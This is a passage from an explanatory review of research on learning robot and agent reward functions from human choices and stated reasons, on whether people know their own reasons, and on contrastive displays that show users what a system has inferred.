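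The large red box scores *a* + *b* and the small blue one scores 0. Learning from choices alone raises the weights *a* and *b* together, because only their sum affects the prediction. If both reach 1, a large blue box and a small red box each score 1, and the program cannot choose between them.

Now the owner adds "because it's bigger", which has the vector (1, 0). The reason loss becomes −log σ(*a*), which raises the weight on size. The equality loss becomes *b*², which shrinks the weight on colour. The table leaves out the ratio regulariser and uses a step size of 0.25.

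| Updates | Weight on size | Weight on colour | Probability of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The inequality variant also pushes the colour weight towards zero here, but more weakly. When both weights are 1, its gradient on the colour weight is 0.38, compared with 2 for the equality variant. If the size weight has grown to 4, the gradient is only 0.04, because size already explains the choice so well that removing colour hardly reduces the loss.

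The example simplifies the problem by fixing which number size affects and which number colour affects, whereas a real network has to learn this. If large boxes are always red, the network can satisfy the reason loss by treating redness as part of "larger". The experiments made this shortcut harder to learn by training on several tasks together. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but the reason was the same in both, so treating redness as part of "larger" would have helped with one task and hurt with the other.

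### How well ReCouPLe worked

The main tests used simulated scenes with two cubes, and the preferred trajectory always handled the larger one. The table shows the share of new pairs each model judged correctly after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours.

| What the model learned from | Pick, two tasks | Place, two tasks | Pull, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, one task at a time | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
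| Choices, all tasks together | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Choices with a simple reason loss | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The simple reason loss trains the network to give the preferred trajectory a higher score in the reason's direction, but it doesn't require the total reward to depend on that score. For example, the network can learn what "larger" means and still assign higher reward for red.

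The equality variant did much better on picking and placing, but slightly worse on pulling than every other method, including choices alone. Training on four tasks instead of two lowered its score on picking from 0.82 to 0.77, but raised the score for choices pooled from all tasks from 0.60 to 0.71. More varied tasks can therefore provide some of the benefit of giving a reason.

The models made worse mistakes when their input was camera images instead of exact measurements. On the two-task picking test, models trained on choices scored 0.17, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so they were mostly relying on colour. The equality variant scored 0.71.

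People would not have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the equality variant scored 0.78 on picking. With reasons for every pair, it scored 0.73 after 200 pairs per task, compared with 0.69 for choices alone after 2,000. On placing, though, 2,000 choices alone did slightly better than 200 with reasons (0.77 against 0.75). Replacing the single stock reason with 16 different wordings raised the picking score from 0.82 to 0.87, so the method did not depend on one phrase.

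Removing the equality loss reduced average accuracy on the two swapped tasks from 0.87 to 0.73. Also removing the ratio regulariser made no further difference on those tasks and only a small difference with four tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from stopping the rest of the reward from explaining the choice.

Shared reasons can also carry over to a new task. In another experiment, a robot arm learned to push a puck, to push it past a wall, and to lift it past a wall. The researchers then tested the reward function on lifting the puck with no wall. The equality variant was correct on 66% of the new pairs and the inequality variant on 63%, compared with 55% for choices alone. Even the highest of these figures is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to full accuracy.

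The equality loss is less suitable when people care about several things. An owner might prefer one trajectory "because it's farther from the stove" and another "because it's faster". The loss shrinks the weight on speed after the first reason and the weight on distance after the second, though the owner cares about both. In a test with varied reasons and misleading floor colours, the inequality variant did better, scoring 0.79 on pushing against 0.71 for the equality loss.

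All the reasons in these tests were synthetic. In the cube tasks, the program attached "the cube is larger", or a paraphrase, to every pair. In the puck tasks, it chose reasons at random, weighted towards the parts of the known reward function that had contributed most to the preference. The tests therefore can't show how well ReCouPLe would work when people misjudge their own reasons.

### Predicting the reason as well as the reward

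In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives. For each pair, they chose the better drive and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A single network learned to predict both the reward and the reasons. The idea is that a network that has to predict "safe clearance" will keep information about obstacles, which it can then use to predict the reward.

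They also tried regularisation that penalises large rewards and sudden changes in them, which requires nothing more from the people giving feedback. The vehicle then practised with a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the reward learned from human feedback. Three judges later compared drives without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the vehicle reached its goal safely and how often the judges preferred its drives, for two weights on the human reward.

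| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Choices with regularisation | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Training with reasons made the judges like the drives much more, but regularisation alone did at least as well. Adding reasons to a regularised model kept the vehicle slightly farther from obstacles but didn't make the judges like its drives more, and at the higher weight the success rate fell. The design may waste some of the information in the reasons because, as with the simple reason loss, the reward doesn't have to depend on the stated reason. The network also predicts the reasons from the preferred drive alone,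 though people were explaining how it differed from the rejected drive.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these methods assume that people can say why they prefer something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

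Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found similar behaviour in people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant, shown the answer they had rejected about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

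Many of these preferences may have been weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and they couldn't see both answers while explaining their choice. Some of their explanations also fitted the answer they had originally chosen. But people can produce a reason for a choice they didn't make, and in Wu's study these explanations were no shorter or quicker than the genuine ones, so a program could not have used either measure to filter them out.

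Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. They had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

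Other people then saw all of someone's choices and tried to work out that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, even though only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their preferences that others can't easily infer from their choices. But accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that Morris and colleagues measured explained the variation.

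These findings can be reconciled because the tasks differed. Morris and colleagues' participants saw the attributes listed and reported on many choices at once, and the researchers had told them to notice how they were choosing. The people with the stockings had to explain one choice, and few people would think of position as a reason to buy something. Picking a reason from a list of features is more like the task in Morris and colleagues' study, and explaining a close choice freely is more like the stocking task. A designer should probably trust reasons less when the choice was close, and let people say that they don't know.

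A stated reason can also be wrong about why a person made a choice and still reflect what they like. Someone who takes the rightmost stockings because of their position, but says they are softer, may well like soft stockings. Softness is then a better guide than position for choosing their next pair. But the stockings were identical, so ReCouPLe's reason loss would train the network to find a difference in softness that didn't exist. A program that can measure the feature should first check that the chosen option is better in that respect. The same check could catch some of the explanations in Wu's study, such as those that praised the chosen answer for a fact that only the rejected answer contained.

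Basu and colleagues' formula allows for some mistakes by treating a reason as noisy evidence. When the owner preferred D to C because of the distance, the robot's belief in the correct weights rose from 50% to 73%. If half of all reasons were random guesses, it should rise only to 62%. ReCouPLe makes no such allowance, but it can still work despite a few random mistakes. In the box example, if one reason in five wrongly names the colour, the equality variant learns weights of about 0.67 for size and 0.06 for colour. If half the reasons are wrong, the weights are equal, and the program does no better than with choices alone.

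Neither method can correct a mistake that most people make in the same direction, such as saying they prefer a slow robot because it is safer when they actually find fast ones annoying.

The program can test a reason by offering another choice. If the reason is "because it's bigger," the owner should prefer a large blue box to a small red one. Tien and colleagues suggest asking for feedback repeatedly during training to separate the features that matter from those that merely occur alongside them. With many features there are too many pairs to try, but the program can use the reason to choose which pair to show first. If the owner picks the small red box, the program has learned from one extra question that the reason was wrong or incomplete.

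## Showing people what the system inferred

A question about two boxes can test one reason for a choice, but answering it doesn't show the owner what the program has inferred. The owner can't object to a learned preference for red boxes without knowing about it. Tien and colleagues found that a program can predict new choices well and still have made such mistakes.

Contrast can also help a system show a person what it has inferred. The system presents a fact and a foil, and the person confirms or objects. Suppose the spoon arm has wrongly learned weights of 1 for distance and 2 for speed. It shows its owner trajectories A and B with the scores 1.8 and 1.6. The owner would score them 1.2 and 1.7, and can see that the order is wrong without thinking about weights.

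### Pairs of behaviours with their scores

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automatically pair a short stretch of an attempt with an alternative that starts from the same state, and show the average reward per step for both. In one example, a car gets +4 for driving straight on and +2 for swerving. The program builds each alternative from actions the agent can take, so every alternative is possible.

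The viewer of that example faces the same problem as a program learning from the boxes. The reward function penalises something about the swerve, but the viewer can't tell whether it is the turn itself or the closeness to the other lane. A foil should therefore differ from the fact in few ways. This is one of six criteria the program uses to judge possible pairs.

| Criterion | What the program favours | How it measures this |
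|---|---|---|
| Validity | Stretches with very different scores | Size of the gap between their average rewards |
| Proximity | Stretches that are otherwise similar | Distance between the closest-matching steps, counting positions, actions and objects |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Differences in length and starting time, and whether the foil scores higher or lower than the fact |
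| State importance | Starting points where the choice of action matters | How strongly the agent's policy favours some actions there |
| Realisticness | Foils that the trained agent might produce | The foil's average reward minus the fact's |
| Sparsity | Short stretches | Total number of steps |

A weighted sum of the six gives each pair a single quality score. The main method searches for the best pair as follows:

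1. Pick a moment in the recorded attempt as the starting point.
2. Try out an action, continue with random ones until the stretch ends, and calculate the quality of the resulting pair. At each step, there is a 35% chance of stopping.
3. After ten such trials, keep the most promising action and repeat the search from the state it leads to, until stopping is the best option.
4. Cut a stretch of the same length out of the original attempt, beginning at the same moment.
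5. Repeat this for every moment in the attempt and show the best pair.

A simpler method departs from the original attempt three times and then lets the agent continue as usual. It takes about 5 seconds per pair, compared with 15 for the search, but finds lower-quality pairs.

Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of people in their tests. They used only one reward function, learned from recordings of a program that rescued people from a burning building in a grid world. The network received 46 measurements of each stretch, such as the average distance to an object. It was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of new ones. It learned the most from pairs produced by the search and much less from randomly generated pairs. But the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained no more than 36% of the variation.

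Validity mattered most for how much the network learned, while favouring short stretches hardly helped. Short stretches may help people more, because people can't compare dozens of measurements at once, but very short ones could also mislead them. The search produced stretches of under three steps on average. A step towards a fire extinguisher may earn little reward at the time and still be right, so someone who judges behaviour by where it leads could object to the step's low score even if the reward function is correct.

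Wehner and colleagues hope that people who find a mistake will respond with new demonstrations or feedback, but the method has no step for this. A designer could record an objection as a pairwise choice of the foil over the fact. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an owner who had the learned weights would choose the foil 45% of the time when it scored 0.2 points lower than the fact, but only 12% of the time when it scored 2 points lower. Pairs with a large gap would therefore be especially useful, because an objection to one is much stronger evidence that the weights are wrong.

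### The action the agent did not take

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a program that shows outcomes instead of scores. In the tests, the agent drives a car on a simulated highway. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action at some moment, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps. A video shows this alternative as a red rectangle that separates from the real car. For its summaries, COViz picks moments where the two versions lead to states that the agent values very differently.

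People watched four scenes for each of three cars, then judged which of two things, such as speed or changing lanes, each car prioritized. Some saw bars that split the agent's expected reward for an action into its parts, either instead of the alternative or alongside it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What people saw | Study 1 (115 people, one display each) | Study 2 (49 people, all three explanations) |
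|---|---|---|
| The car's behaviour only | 31% | – |
| Chosen and unchosen outcomes (COViz) | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The two explanations worked much better together than separately, presumably because the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the video shows what that means on the road. Amitai and colleagues say that either explanation alone beat random guessing, though the scores would be below chance if each question had only two possible answers. People's preferences did not match their accuracy. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last, with one calling it "too confusing".

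Forcing a single action sometimes changes too little. When the researchers tried another way of picking moments, the car often returned to its original path at once, and the two versions looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. COViz could also let the user choose the alternative action, but the studies did not test this. People's answers did not change how the cars drove, so COViz can reveal an unwanted preference, but correcting it requires another method.

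### What an update changed

People who have just given feedback need to know whether it helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The participants knew how many points everything was worth. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and supplied a better move wherever they disagreed with its choice. The program then searched a small set of pre-trained policies for the one that best matched all the corrections so far.

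One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others were warned that updates could make the agent worse, then watched the old and new policies side by side and accepted or rejected the update. They saw both policies on the board they had just commented on, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most, a display Solomon and colleagues call salient contrast.

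Salient contrast helped most with updates that failed to improve the agent's average score over 18 boards. People who saw it correctly rejected 72.7% of these updates, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. The original board worked better for judging whether a helpful update had improved the agent on that board (89.8% against 77.7%).

Solomon and colleagues think people missed the failures because they tend to assume that feedback always helps. The board where people gave feedback may also have misled them. In the group that received only notices, 74% of updates improved the agent on that board, but only 65% improved it on average. Some people who accepted a harmful update may therefore have seen a real improvement that didn't carry over to other boards.

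Salient contrast also led to better agents, with an average final score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for notices alone. At the end, participants could let the agent play for their bonus or play themselves. Salient contrast was the only condition in which people who relied on their agent had better agents than those who played themselves. Yet people rated the original board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour.

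In this study, the user's answer affects learning by determining which policy the next round starts from. But the program does not treat a rejection as evidence about what the person wants, so it could offer the same policy again. It also uses the true reward function to find the most revealing board, which a program outside an experiment doesn't have. Using the learned reward function instead could hide the mistakes that the display should reveal. If the spoon arm's learned reward function ignores noise, for example, two routes that differ only in noise would get the same score, and the program would have no reason to show the owner both.

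### Inferences in plain language

A sentence can state a general preference, while a scene shows how an agent behaves in one case. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that puts a preference model's inferences into words and lets the user edit them. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then groups the reasons into a few dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. It also compares the options on each dimension, and the method uses these comparisons to link each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. The method can then express the user's preferences as weights on these dimensions.

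After each choice, the program shows the three inferences the choice supports most strongly. In one version, the user confirms or removes each inference. In the other, the user can change each inference's level on a five-point scale, which for films runs from preferring to skip something to loving it. People therefore don't have to put their preferences into words themselves, which some of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees struggled to do.

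The edits go straight back into learning. Training finds the weights θ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the weights that the edits imply, with strength μ. Suppose the program infers four times that a user likes action, each time at a level of 0.5, and the user confirms two of these inferences and removes the other two. The implied weight is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, before a final rescaling. Because a removal counts as zero, a user who hates action films and a user who is indifferent to them both get an implied weight of zero if they remove every such inference. With the five-point scale, the first user can say that they dislike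 action.

About 450 people tested the method on moral dilemmas and about 450 on films, with 20 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predictions about the same person's other choices.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmations and removals | +4.5 | −0.7 |
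| Adding edits on the five-point scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The drop of 0.7 is small enough to be chance. Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the program had little else to learn from.

People preferred the summaries that included their edits in every test, even for films, where confirming and removing inferences had not made predictions more accurate. They may have preferred them because they recognised what they had told the program. Comparing preference with accuracy is imperfect here, because the accuracy figures come from models the researchers tuned afterwards, while people judged the summaries they had seen during the study. Still, a user's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it is right. Users also can't correct a preference outside the dimensions the language model generated.

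### Alternative policies on request

Sometimes a person wants to see an alternative that the system has not shown them. Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026), in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, let the user describe it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the spoon arm, two such statements might be

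$$\Diamond\,\text{spoon} \qquad\qquad \Box\,\neg\text{near stove}$$

The first means that the arm picks up the spoon at some point, and the second that it is never near the stove.

The program turns each statement into a reward machine, which gives rewards based on what has happened so far. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a wanted event and loses 1 point the first time it breaks a rule. Another reward machine keeps the new behaviour close to the old by adding 1 point for every action that matches the original policy and subtracting 5 for every action that doesn't. The program then searches for the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. It doesn't add the rewards together, because that would require knowing how much the user cares about each.

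On one test map, the original policy took the shortest path along some cliffs. The user asked for a treasure and for a safe distance from the cliffs. The program returned four policies: the original, one for each request and one for both. On another map, the treasure lay next to a cliff, so no policy could satisfy both requests and the program returned only three. A user who sees these three learns that their requests conflict. In a simulated restaurant, a request never to have two dirty tables at once produced a policy that finished two steps sooner than the original. This alternative shows the user that the waiter's original order of work was inefficient, when they might have assumed there was a good reason for it.

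The user's statements shape the new policies directly, but the method has no access to the original reward function and doesn't update one. It also doesn't use the user's choice among the results, although someone who chooses the safe path over the treasure beside the cliff has shown that safety matters more to them. Lequen and colleagues tested the method without users, and only on small grids where every action has a predictable result. Statements in temporal logic can also differ from what people mean. After the arm has passed near the stove once, the reward machine gives it no further penalty for staying there, but an owner who says "never go near the stove" would surely want it to move away again.

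### When the foil is not the one the person had in mind

In most of these displays, the program chooses the foil, so it may answer a question that the person didn't ask. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) examined this with agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One example agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card, and it prefers using that one. In tests on randomly generated agents, the full explanations varied widely in length, but the contrastive ones stayed short.

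Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. For both systems, median trust was half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

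People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others. In one of the latter, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered only why it hadn't tossed the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it would not have helped someone who wondered why the robot hadn't waited. Winikoff suggests that this kind of mismatch may explain the preference for the full explanation, and recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

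Lower trust can be a good result. Winikoff's systems were trustworthy, so an explanation that made people doubt them did harm. But if the spoon arm has learned to value speed over distance from the stove, a good explanation should make its owner trust it less. Trust ratings can't distinguish the two cases, whereas Solomon and colleagues could check whether people rejected the updates that had made the agent worse.

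Letting the person name the foil could also help the system learn. An owner who asks "Why didn't you go round the table?" probably expected that route. They may only be curious, so the robot could ask whether they would have preferred it.
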